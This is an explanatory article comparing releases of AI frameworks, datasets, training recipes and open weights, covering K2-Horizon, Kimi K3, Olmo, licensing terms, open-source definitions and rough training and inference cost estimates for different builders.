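# Releasing AI toolkits and releasing trained models: who can build AI systems as a result

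## The parts of an AI system and which of them get released

A chatbot or an image generator runs on a model, a very large mathematical function whose behavior depends on numbers, called weights, that a computer has tuned to fit a body of data. The weights and the code that runs them make up the working model. Developers often publish some of what they made or used, and what outsiders can then do depends on which parts they get. A toolkit is software for building, training, adapting or running models, and it contains no trained model. A dataset is the material a model learns from. Releasing the weights gives outsiders the finished model, which anyone with a big enough computer can run without asking the developer. A model whose weights anyone can download is an open-weight model, whatever else its developer publishes.

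### One language model from start to finish

The K2-Horizon model family is a convenient example because its builders published nearly everything. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, describes six language models, the largest with 379 billion weights.

The team first gathered web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in many languages, then used software to generate much more text. The largest model's training text includes about 10 trillion synthetic tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The published datasets total 21.6 terabytes. The team also released the programs that filtered, rewrote and generated the text, which it describes as the part of model development that open releases most rarely disclose. These programs are part of the training recipe, which is the code, settings and data-preparation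 steps used to make a particular model.

Pretraining comes next. It is the first stage of training and usually the most expensive. The weights start as random numbers. At each step, the model predicts each next token in a batch of text, and the software measures how wrong the predictions were (the loss) and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The largest K2-Horizon model trained for 450,000 steps of about 34 million tokens each, or 15.1 trillion tokens in total. It then trained on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, partly so that it could handle much longer documents.

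The team saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights, about every 250 steps. Forty times during pretraining, problems forced it to return to a checkpoint older than the latest one. Near step 199,500, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Going back to an earlier checkpoint fixed this, but the problem soon returned. The run restarted more than 40 times from a single checkpoint, and got past the problem only after the team went back to an even earlier one. The team's published logs and 380 checkpoints preserve much of this history, which a training script does not contain.

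Pretraining yields a model that continues documents. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller dataset, teaches it to answer questions and carry out tasks. Andrej Karpathy explains in *microgpt*, a teaching guide to language models, that the first part of fine-tuning uses the same algorithm as pretraining, with conversations in place of web pages. The K2 Team also used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and training makes successful behavior more likely. The team trained five specialist versions this way, in areas such as search and scientific reasoning, and merged their weights into one model in a few minutes. A last round of training on worked demonstrations used 330 billion tokens, about 2 percent of the pretraining total.

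Inference means running the trained model to get outputs. The weights no longer change, and a user needs the file that holds them. That file is 758 gigabytes for the largest K2-Horizon model and 2.2 gigabytes for the smallest, which the team designed for phones. A service with many users also needs serving software, such as the open program vLLM, which groups requests together, manages memory and can spread a model over several chips. Many builders then add agent software, which gives the model a task and repeatedly carries out the command or file edit that the model writes and feeds back the result. One example is the coding agent Pi. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a running log of the field, describes a Pi plugin for automated research that Tobi Lütke, the head of Shopify, and David Cortés released in March 2026.

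### What a framework does

The core toolkit is the framework, in which people write and train neural networks. PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX are the best known. It is possible to train a small model without one. Karpathy's guide includes a 200-line program in plain Python, with no outside libraries, that trains a model of 4,192 weights on 32,000 first names. After about a minute on a laptop, the model generates plausible new names, such as "kamon" and "karai". The program uses the same basic algorithm as a commercial chatbot, and in Karpathy's words "everything else is just efficiency". Frameworks supply that efficiency, and nobody can train a useful model at scale without it.

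The largest saving in human labor comes from automatic differentiation. To improve a model, the software must know for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. That quantity is the gradient. PyTorch's tutorials show the work involved on a model with only four weights, which fits the curve

ŷ = a + bx + cx² + dx³

to the function sin x by minimizing the loss L = Σ(ŷ − sin x)². Calculus gives the gradient for each weight; for c it is Σ 2(ŷ − sin x)x². In PyTorch's *Warm-up* the programmer derives all four formulas and types them in. In PyTorch's *Tensors and autograd* the framework finds them. Simplified, the difference looks like this:

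```
# Without a framework
error  = 2 * (predicted - target)
grad_a = error.sum()
grad_b = (error * x).sum()
grad_c = (error * x**2).sum()
grad_d = (error * x**3).sum()

# With PyTorch
loss.backward()
```

This is a convenience for four weights, but deriving the gradients by hand for a network of 61 layers, the depth of the largest K2-Horizon model, would be slow and error-prone, and every design change would mean redoing part of the work. The framework avoids this by recording each arithmetic operation as it happens, along with how its output changes with its inputs. It then works backward from the loss, multiplying these rates of change along each path and adding the results. If L = ab + a, with a = 2 and b = 3, then a affects L along two paths, so its gradient is 3 + 1 = 4, and raising a by 0.001 raises L by 0.004.

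Justin Johnson's *Learning PyTorch with Examples* lists one other main feature: arrays of numbers that can run on graphics chips (GPUs). These chips do huge numbers of multiplications at once, while Karpathy's small program does them one at a time. In the PyTorch tutorial, the programmer writes no chip-specific code; one line checks whether the computer has such a chip, and another sends the work there.

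Large models are also too big to fit on one chip. The K2 Team trained on Nvidia H200s with 141 gigabytes of memory each. Holding the largest model's finished weights would take six of them, and training also has to store gradients and other running totals for every weight. PyTorch includes a method for splitting a model across chips, called fully sharded data parallelism. Each chip stores a slice of the model, collects the rest of a layer from the other chips when it needs to compute that layer, and then discards it. The method also splits each batch of text, so that every group of chips works on different documents. The K2 Team built its own toolkit, xLLM, on top of this method. xLLM also divides individual layers among the eight chips inside each server, whose connections are fast enough for the constant traffic. Each chip therefore holds roughly 1/(8 × D) of the model, where D is the number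 of ways the team has split the data.

A framework contains extensive code for building and training models, but no knowledge of any subject. Brookings' *How open-source software shapes AI policy* credits open-source software with reducing the mathematical and technical knowledge that people need to use AI. However, a new installation of PyTorch cannot complete a sentence until someone trains a language model or loads one that is already trained.

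### What developers publish and what they withhold

Companies released tools for building AI before they released trained models. Jeff Dean and Rajat Monga (2015), in *TensorFlow*, announced on November 9, 2015 that Google was giving its framework away. Its predecessor had depended so heavily on Google's internal systems that sharing research code with outsiders was nearly impossible. They planned to release a fully trained vision model "soon". Facebook later released its own framework, PyTorch. From 2018 laboratories also published pretrained language models, including Google's BERT. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) traces the model-sharing site Hugging Face back to 2019, when it began distributing BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2 in PyTorch form. In February 2023 Meta published the code for its language model LLaMA, and the weights leaked a week later, according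 to James Ostrowski (2024), in *Regulating Machine Learning Open-Source Software*. Outside developers were soon building on them. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, after which newspaper coverage of openness in AI rose sharply, according to Paris, Guo and Moon, in *One of Silicon Valley's Most Divisive Topics*. On July 27, 2026 Moonshot AI, of Beijing, published the 2.8 trillion weights of its model Kimi K3. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

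Today the major frameworks are almost always public, but developers differ on whether to release weights. Paris and colleagues contrast OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, whose developers keep the weights private, with Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, whose developers published the weights but not the training data or training code. OLMo's developers published all three.

Developers most often hold back data and recipes. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the official documents for 41 model releases against 24 criteria on pretraining. None of the 27 open-weight releases gave access to the training code or enough information to replicate the data, while all 14 in their open-source group did both. Islam and Zaman used the availability of code and data to sort the releases into these groups, so this split is less informative than their other counts for the open-weight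 group. Twenty-three of the 27 stated how much data went into pretraining, but only five adequately explained how the developer had acquired it, and none gave an adequate breakdown by subject area. Disclosure does not reliably improve with time. Meta's report on the first Llama named its data sources and the share drawn from each, but the later reports that Islam and Zaman examined have no equivalent. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of large developers, also lists training data and computing power among the subjects on which companies are most opaque.

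Downloads have also shifted away from models that disclose their training data. Longpre and colleagues found that these models' share of Hugging Face downloads fell from 79.3 percent in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025. The share depends on both what developers publish and which models people download, so it cannot show how much of the fall is due to growing secrecy.

Some releases combine several of these parts. Lv (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that Moonshot released a technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure with the Kimi K3 weights. The headline calls the model open source, but Willison points out that Moonshot's own materials use the term "open weight". People disagree about how much a developer must publish, and on what terms, to call a model open source. Developers can also release a recipe without an important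 model. Karpathy's nanochat is about 8,000 lines of code, mostly Python using PyTorch, and Willison notes in *nanochat* that it can train a small chat model for around $100.

| Artifact | Where it comes in | Usual practice | Example from 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | All training, much inference | Published | PyTorch, as used for K2-Horizon |
| Datasets | Pretraining and fine-tuning | Withheld | K2-Horizon's 21.6 terabytes, an exception |
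| Training recipe | Pretraining and fine-tuning | Withheld, or described only in part | nanochat and K2-Horizon, both exceptions |
| Weights | Product of training | Divided | Kimi K3 (published); Claude (withheld) |
| Serving software | Inference | Widely used programs are public | vLLM |
| Agent software | Inference | Mixed | Plugin for the coding agent Pi |

Kimi K3 also shows that releasing weights has a different effect from releasing tools. Moonshot unveiled the model on July 17, 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. When the weights came out, Willison found seven providers already offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Those companies needed chips, serving software and people who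 could operate both, but they could offer the model without Moonshot's data or training recipe and without pretraining anything. PyTorch had been free to all of them for years, but access to it had not given any of them a model like K3. Ostrowski names the main reason, which is that training from scratch takes computing power that most people cannot afford and that a license cannot provide.

A toolkit lets people build a model if they can get everything else they need, while released weights give them a trained model. Who benefits from each, and do the arguments for releasing toolkits also apply to releasing weights?

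## Checking what a release contains and permits

Before using a release, a builder needs to know which parts it includes and what the license on each part allows. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) uses "completeness" for how much of a model's development the release includes and "openness" for how freely the licenses let people use it. A release can do well on one and badly on the other, so it is worth checking the files and licenses before relying on an announcement that calls a release "open".

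### Reading a release part by part

White and colleagues wrote their checking steps for developers who are classifying their own models, but a recipient can follow much the same order.

1. List the code, weights, datasets, training recipe and documentation separately. The places to look are the code repository, the download page and the model card, a short document on what a model is for and how it performed. A copy of the Kimi K3 repository on Hugging Face has 118 files, 96 of which hold weights. These take up nearly all of the download, which leaves no room for a pretraining dataset.

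2. Check that the promised parts are there. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct* covers a model that the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, released in December 2025. The card lists training logs as "coming soon" and offers only the final few checkpoints for this version, because of a technical problem. The builders of *K2-Horizon* published their pretraining data, but for the later stages they offer programs that can regenerate it. Running those programs takes computing power and would probably produce similar text, not the same text.

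3. Find the license on each part. The K2 Team put Apache 2.0, a software license, on its models and most of its datasets, but its web text has a Creative Commons license that requires credit. Many releases have no license at all. White and colleagues cite a count in which this was true of about 65 percent of models and 72 percent of datasets on Hugging Face. A missing license does not give permission, and copyright law generally leaves the recipient without any.

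4. Trace what the developer built on. Some people fine-tune a model that has a restrictive license and then publish the result under Apache 2.0, which White and colleagues point out they have no right to do. Anyone who relies on the new license could then break the original one. The full ancestry can be very long. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traces Olmo 3 Instruct back to 409 earlier artifacts, up to eight steps removed, and counts only those that public documentation reveals. Few recipients will check 409 licenses, but the base model and the main datasets are a sensible minimum.

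### Permissive licenses

The MIT, BSD and Apache 2.0 licenses are called permissive because they let anyone use, change, share and sell the software for any purpose. The main condition is that people who pass it on keep the copyright notice and license text. The three-clause BSD license also forbids using the developers' names to promote a product. PyTorch has a BSD-style license, so a company can build it into a paid product without publishing its own code or asking permission.

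The Apache 2.0 license grants rights under the contributors' patents and withdraws them from anyone who sues claiming that the software infringes a patent. People who distribute changed files must also state that they changed them.

Lawyers wrote these licenses for software, and the terms fit weights awkwardly. White and colleagues argue that weights are data and belong under an open-data license, and they call using software licenses for weights an untested legal gray area. On May 28, 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) released OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive license that covers a model together with its data, code and documents. In August the foundation asked the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the list of approved open source licenses, to approve it. Dolan (2026), writing for the foundation in *For Approval*, reported that Nvidia had already adopted the license for 19 models.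 It grants copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights and puts no limits on what people do with the model's outputs. Recipients are still responsible for clearing any rights that other people hold in the material, so a permissive license does not settle a claim by, for example, an author whose books were in the training data.

### Licenses with size or use restrictions

Moonshot AI's license for Kimi K3 starts much like the MIT License, then adds conditions based on the size of the business. Willison notes that the July 2025 license for the company's earlier K2 model added only one condition. It required any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. The K3 license keeps that rule and adds another for "Model as a Service" companies, which give customers fairly direct access to a language model, usually through an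 API (a connection that lets other software send requests to it). If such a company and its affiliates have total revenue above $20 million over any 12 months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

Under K3's license, a bank that uses the model only internally needs no agreement, whatever its revenue. A start-up with $3 million in revenue that sells K3 through an API doesn't need one either. A cloud company with $50 million in revenue does need one, even if K3 would bring in only a few thousand dollars, because the license counts the company's total revenue. On a literal reading, a company of that size that hosts other developers' models needs an agreement even to put K3 in its own app. The license exempts access through Moonshot's own products or its certified partners.

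Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" and argues that almost all cloud platforms that resell models already exceed it. If so, Moonshot has a say over nearly every company that might compete with it in hosting K3.

Other licenses restrict what people use the model for. BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience research project, has such a license, so White and colleagues classify it as "source-available" instead of open. Some developers also forbid distillation (training another model on their model's outputs), even when the weights are free to download.

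A model card can also contain guidance that is hard to reconcile with the license. Ai2 licenses Olmo 3.1 under Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use, but adds that the model is "intended for research and educational use" in line with its guidelines. This seems to be a statement of purpose rather than an extra license condition, but a company planning to sell a product based on the model might still want to ask Ai2.

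### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition on October 28, 2024, after two years of work, as BigDATAwire (2024) reported. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, an AI system is open source if people are free to

- use it for any purpose without asking permission;
- study how it works and inspect its components;
- modify it for any purpose, including to change its output;
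- share it, with or without changes, for any purpose.

People also need something practical to work from, which for ordinary software is the source code that programmers edit directly. For a machine-learning system, the definition requires three things. The first is all the code used to train and run the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data, under an approved license. The second is the weights, on approved terms. The third is "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. It must describe all the training data, including data the developer cannot share, and explain how the developer obtained, selected, labeled and filtered it. It must also list which data is publicly available or for sale, and where to get it.

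A developer who wants to call only the weights open source has to meet the same requirements, so licensing them under Apache 2.0 is not enough.

The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* lists models that volunteers used to test the definition. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because of missing parts, unsuitable legal terms or both. BLOOM would probably have passed with a different license. These were trial results, and the Initiative does not certify individual systems.

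Most of the criticism was about data. BigDATAwire said that not requiring its publication left a gap that someone would eventually have to fill. On the Initiative's own forum, a participant in the thread *The data requirement* objected that an early draft was "really just a transparency requirement" and suggested asking for enough information to replicate the entire dataset. The final wording is stricter than that draft. It is still weaker than the suggestion, because two different datasets can produce roughly equivalent models. In another thread, *Explaining the concept of Data information*, a participant passed on Julia Ferraioli's complaint that "skilled person" is vague.

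The Initiative replies that a rule requiring all the data would confine open source AI to a tiny niche. A hospital cannot publish its patients' records, and a law that allows training on a text may not allow anyone to redistribute it. An article on All Things Open cites the European Union's exceptions for text and data mining as an example of such a law. The Initiative still expects developers to share data when the law lets them. It also argues that training data is not equivalent to source code, since people who modify a trained model do not necessarily go back to the data. Volunteers who helped to draft the definition judged the training and data-processing code more important for modifying a model.

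This is a good answer for people who want to modify a model, but a weaker one for people who want to study it. A researcher who wants to know whether a model's training data included the answers to a test needs to search the data, and a description will rarely settle the question. The Initiative acknowledges that public data can disappear as links break. The critics' version has a drawback too, because it would deny the label to any model trained on confidential medical records, however much else its developer published.

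### The Model Openness Framework

The definition is pass or fail, which Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) describes as a "take it or leave it approach". White and colleagues' framework sorts releases into three classes by completeness, and each class includes everything in the one before it:

- Class III, "Open Model": the architecture (the model's design, as code), the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, a model card and a data card that summarizes the training data.
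- Class II, "Open Tooling": also the code for training, running and testing the model, the test data, and supporting tools.
- Class I, "Open Science": also a research paper, the training datasets, the code that prepared them, intermediate checkpoints and training logs.

Every required part must have a suitable open license, except that a Class I developer can publish datasets under any license or none. Outsiders can then read the data but may not be allowed to reuse it. If the license on the weights restricts use, the release gets no class, however much else the developer published.

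The framework and the definition can give different results for the same release. A model whose weights are published under Apache 2.0 with good documentation can reach the framework's Class III, but it does not meet the Open Source AI Definition unless the developer also releases the training code and information about the data. Class I is stricter than the definition about data because it requires the datasets themselves, not just a description. On a strict reading, even K2-Horizon might not qualify for Class I, since its developers did not publish the data for the later training stages. Developers classify their own models, and no central authority checks the classifications, although other people can dispute them.

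### Three releases compared

| | PyTorch | Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main parts published | Source code and documentation; no trained model | Weights, training data, training and testing code, checkpoints | Weights, code for running them, technical report, some training infrastructure |
| License | BSD-style | Apache 2.0 for the model; datasets need a separate check | Kimi K3 License |
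| Inspect | All the code | The model, its training data and its recipe | The model's design and weights, but not its training data |
| Reproduce | Build the software from its source code | Repeat the training, though not exactly | Run the model and repeat tests of it, but not repeat its training |
| Change | Anything | The weights, data or recipe, including by retraining from the start | The weights, by fine-tuning or other adaptation |
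| Sell | Original or changed versions, keeping the notices | Original or changed versions, keeping the notices | Original or changed versions, but large businesses face extra conditions |

PyTorch is the simplest case because it is ordinary software. Its source code is available under a BSD-style license, which lets recipients do almost anything with it.

The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry links to three published datasets behind the base model, the largest of which is a mix of 5.5 trillion tokens. Ai2 also published separate toolkits for pretraining, later training and evaluation. However, the card for the 32-billion-weight Instruct model names several datasets labeled "7B" and "Think", which are the names of other models in the family. To repeat the training, a builder would have to find out from the paper or code which datasets Ai2 used. The missing logs could also keep this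 version out of Class I until Ai2 publishes them.

Kimi K3 fails the Open Source AI Definition on both data and license terms. Publishing every training document would not be enough to meet the definition, because the license would still require some companies to ask permission.

### Are open weights enough?

In the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (September 16, 2026), Katie Steen-James agrees that released weights are useful because they let users run a model on their own computers, choose who hosts it and fine-tune it on private data. But Steen-James argues that users can only partly study or modify a model with the weights alone. As an example of what more complete releases allow, the post describes an experiment in which researchers added new information to Olmo's training data and observed how the model memorized and forgot it.

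Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, objected more harshly in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, after Meta released an open-weight model and The New York Times called it open source. He compares such a release to a cake without the recipe, because people can add icing but cannot change the ingredients. A developer who thinks a model would be safer without text from Reddit cannot remove that text and retrain. A regulator cannot look for bias in the training data, and a scientist cannot tell how much of an answer the model is repeating from that data.

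Companies that release weights emphasize what builders can do with them. In *Trinity is moving to OpenMDW-1.1*, Arcee AI tells users that they can inspect, fine-tune, host, distill and sell its Trinity models, and describes this as "full ownership" of what they build. White and colleagues partly support this view, since they consider a Class III release enough to study, modify and build on a model, although not to reproduce it or confirm everything its developer claims.

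Much of the disagreement comes from picturing different users. Removing Reddit from the training data is useful only to someone who can afford to retrain the model. Most builders start from a finished model, so suitably licensed weights will often be enough for them. Marcus's points about inspection matter to far more people, because one researcher with access to the data can check a developer's claims on behalf of everyone who uses the model. If test questions leaked into the training data, published scores could mislead every customer who compares them, including those who would never train a model.

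The choice of words also matters commercially and legally, since some laws exempt open source AI from certain duties. In June 2026 the G7 digital ministers rejected a simple division into open and closed and called for shared terms, according to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*. "Open weight" is more accurate than "open source" for K3, but a buyer can't infer the license from it. Trinity and K3 are both open-weight models, yet a hosting company with $50 million in revenue can sell access to Trinity without asking Arcee but needs a signed agreement with Moonshot to sell access to K3.

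## Costing what a builder can do with each kind of release

A builder with permission to use a release still has to pay for the chips. Three steps give a rough cost for training a model:

1. Estimate the training compute, C ≈ 6 × N × D. C is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it trains on.
2. Divide C by the number of FLOP a chip gets through per second, then by 3,600, to get chip-hours.
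3. Multiply by the rental price of one chip for one hour.

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per weight for each training token. When a model processes a token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 FLOP, and inference needs only these. Training also requires finding the gradients, which takes about 4 more because the software has to work out how the loss depends on each layer's inputs as well as on its weights.

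The examples below assume a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. This is about 40 percent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory that peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. The rest of the time, the chip is mostly waiting for data from memory or other chips. Using the peak speed in the calculation would underestimate the cost by a factor of 2.5.

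The round figure of $2 an hour for renting an H100 is now too low. On November 28, 2026, the price was $2.95, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Prices also depend on who is buying and when. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found a median advertised price of $3.53 in mid-October, well above what customers actually paid. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported an earlier rise from $2.69 to $3.28 in a single month.

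A newer chip can be a worse deal. Nvidia's B200 does 16-bit arithmetic a little over twice as fast as the H100, but in late November it cost $9.52 an hour, more than three times as much as the H100.

### What training costs

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 | Cost at $2.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a 7-billion-weight model on 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ | 0.3 | $0.58 | $0.86 |
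| Pretrain that model on 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10²² | 58,000 | $117,000 | $172,000 |
| Pretrain a model like Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 million | $4.1 million | $6.1 million |
| A run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ | 69 million | $139 million | $205 million |

With a toolkit and open data, a builder could train the 7-billion-weight model. Training would take 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, one chip would need 210 million seconds, or about 58,000 hours, and 64 rented chips would need 38 days. PyTorch can split the work among them, and Ai2's published data has more than enough text. The result would be about the size of the smallest Llama 2 model from 2023, which Meta also trained on 2 trillion tokens, but far less capable than the best open-weight models of 2026.

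If someone else has already published such a model, a builder can fine-tune it on 10 million tokens (roughly 7 million words of English) in about 18 minutes on one chip, for less than a dollar. Pretraining uses 200,000 times as many tokens, so it costs 200,000 times as much.

Memory complicates the fine-tuning estimate. Changing every weight by the usual method takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, including gradients and running totals. This model would therefore need 112 gigabytes, which requires two H100s. Sharing the work, they would finish in about nine minutes. Builders commonly avoid needing the second chip by freezing the original weights and training a small number of added ones, called an adapter. The frozen model takes only 14 gigabytes, so one chip is enough. Adapters also need less arithmetic, since the software can skip the gradients for the frozen weights.

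Almost no one can do a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, which would take 10,000 chips more than nine months, or 100,000 chips about a month. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, puts most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 below 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. That figure includes the reinforcement learning after pretraining, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. A reply to that post suggests that Anthropic's largest models probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

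At current prices, $205 million is probably more than enough to rent the chips for the final training run of many leading models. But a company that spent that much might not get a model as good as Claude. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement covered by IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. Anthropic does not publish its training recipe, which includes the methods behind that efficiency.

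### Where these estimates go wrong

The cost of mixture-of-experts models is the easiest to get wrong, because they use only a small part of their weights for each token. Their layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small routing component chooses a few of them for each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* lists 1 trillion total weights, 32 billion of them used per token, and 15.5 trillion tokens of pretraining. N should be 32 billion, which gives the $6.1 million in the table. Using the full trillion would give about $190 million, 31 times too much.

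Most other errors in the estimate understate the cost of training. The formula covers only a single run that works the first time, and K2-Horizon's did not. Builders also test data mixes and settings on smaller models before the main run. If tests and restarts use as much computing as the final run, the bill for the 7-billion-weight model doubles from $172,000 to $344,000. For a model of this size, staff can easily cost more than the final run. Two engineers paid $200,000 a year would add $200,000 if the project took six months.

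Preparing the data can also take a lot of compute. Generating synthetic text with another model takes about 2 FLOP per active weight per token, so producing 1 trillion tokens with a model like Kimi K2 would take 6.4 × 10²² FLOP. That is about three-quarters of the compute for pretraining the 7-billion-weight model. Builders who use published datasets don't have to repeat this work.

An estimate based on pretraining alone could now miss a large part of the compute used to train a model. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining used 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now rely much more on other methods, including distillation and training models to reason.

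These later stages can also add a lot of capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for three successive Sonnet models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Their pretraining losses were almost identical, but their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index rose from 130 to 133 to 140. People who download open weights can try for similar gains without paying for pretraining, although the figures don't include what Anthropic spent to achieve those gains.

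Finally, the formula leaves out the computation that relates each token to the earlier ones in a document. This is a small part of the total for short documents but can be a large part for very long ones.

### The hardware needed to run open weights

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold all the model's weights in fast memory. The memory needed, in bytes, is the number of weights times the number of bits per weight, divided by 8. Training usually uses 16 bits per weight. Rounding the weights to 4 bits reduces accuracy somewhat, but most models still work well.

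| Model | Total weights | Memory at 4 bits | What can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small open-weight model | 7 billion | 3.5 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 32 billion | 16 GB | A laptop with 32 GB of memory |
| Largest K2-Horizon model | 379 billion | 190 GB | Three 80 GB chips |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | At least 18 such chips |

Even a mixture-of-experts model has to run on a machine with enough memory for all its weights. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, states that the model uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token, choosing 16 of 896 experts. All the experts have to be in memory because the next token may need different ones. This design does make a model much cheaper to train than its size suggests.

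K3 needs more than the minimum of 18 chips. Moonshot already publishes the weights in a 4-bit format, but the download is 1.56 terabytes, partly because the format also stores scaling factors for small groups of weights, so holding it takes 20 chips. Each conversation the model is handling needs more memory, and data centers usually rent out these chips in servers of eight, so 24 is a realistic number. At $2.95 an hour each, 24 chips cost $71 an hour, or about $52,000 a month. The card also lists a Dell server with Nvidia's newer B300 chips. Eight of those have enough memory for K3, but at EconoTimes' late-November price of $10.85 an hour each, they would cost more, $87 an hour.

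An individual could pay $71 to try K3 for an hour. Using it regularly this way makes little sense, because the chips cost the same whether they serve one person or hundreds. If the model writes 50 tokens per second for a single user, it produces 180,000 tokens an hour, at a cost of $393 per million. A busy host can process many people's requests together. If its chips ran at the speed assumed for training, the arithmetic for a million tokens would cost about 43 cents. Real hosts pay more because chips work less efficiently when generating text, but they still pay far less than $393 per million.

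Companies and universities are the first to run the largest open-weight models because they have enough users to keep the machines busy and can employ people to run them. Most individuals use K3 through one of these hosts and pay by the token. They benefit from competition between hosts, but their prompts still go to somebody else's computer.

Small models, by contrast, can run on a laptop. The laptop has to read the whole model from memory for each token it writes, so with a 3.5-gigabyte model and memory that delivers 100 gigabytes per second, it can write at most about 29 tokens per second. That is faster than most people read. After the download, the only further cost is electricity, and private documents can stay on the laptop.

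The memory problem is most severe when fine-tuning K3. The arithmetic for 10 million tokens would take about four chip-hours and cost around $13, but changing every weight by the usual method would need about 45 terabytes of memory, or 560 chips. Training an adapter, a small set of added weights, needs little more hardware than inference. Most outside builders who adapt K3 at all will therefore use this method.

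### What four builders can do

The table assumes a student has $500 to spend on computing, a start-up $250,000, a university or small state $10 million, and a large company $500 million. It uses the $2.95 price and leaves out staff costs, so the first two columns are optimistic.

| Builder | Toolkit only | Toolkit plus data | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Train tiny models on text they collect themselves | Pretrain 1 billion weights on 40 billion tokens, for about $490 | Run a 7-billion-weight model on a laptop and fine-tune it for about a dollar |
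| Start-up | Afford the chips for a 7-billion-weight model, but first collect and clean 2 trillion tokens | Pretrain that model for about $172,000, with little left for mistakes | Fine-tune small models many times over, or run K3 for nearly five months |
| University or small state | Pay for a run like Kimi K2's, but need a large data team first | Do that run for about $6 million and add text in a local language | Run K3 all year for about $620,000 and keep private data in-house |
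| Large company | Pretrain a leading model with its own data and staff | Save some data work | Skip pretraining, or study a competitor's model |

Releasing weights makes the most difference to the student and the start-up. With a toolkit and open data, the student can learn how pretraining works, but the resulting model will be much worse than one they could download for free. The start-up could pretrain its own model, but would spend most of its budget on something it could have downloaded for free. It could even afford to use K3 for a few months, without paying for the pretraining Moonshot did. If Moonshot used as many tokens for K3 as for K2, that pretraining would cost about $20 million at current prices.

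Published data matters more to the university, which can afford a serious pretraining run but may not have a team that can assemble trillions of tokens. A state that wants a model in its own language, or wants to know exactly what went into one, has a reason to pretrain even when better weights are available. These releases add least to what the large company can build, because it can pay for almost everything itself, but skipping one large run could save it more than the other three builders' budgets combined.

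Some small states may be unable to get advanced chips even if they have the money. EconoTimes reported in late November that Nvidia had asked its manufacturing partners to hold server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, as the United States tightened its controls on Chinese access to advanced chips. Weights for a small model are more useful than a framework to a builder who cannot get any of these chips.

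### How falling costs change the table

Better training methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and tests on a single scale to compare models from different years that had never been run on the same tests. They estimated that training becomes about six times more efficient each year. If that continues and chip prices stay the same, matching today's $172,000 model would cost about $29,000 in a year and $4,800 in two. The cost of matching the $205 million run would fall to about $5.7 million in two years, which is within the university's budget.

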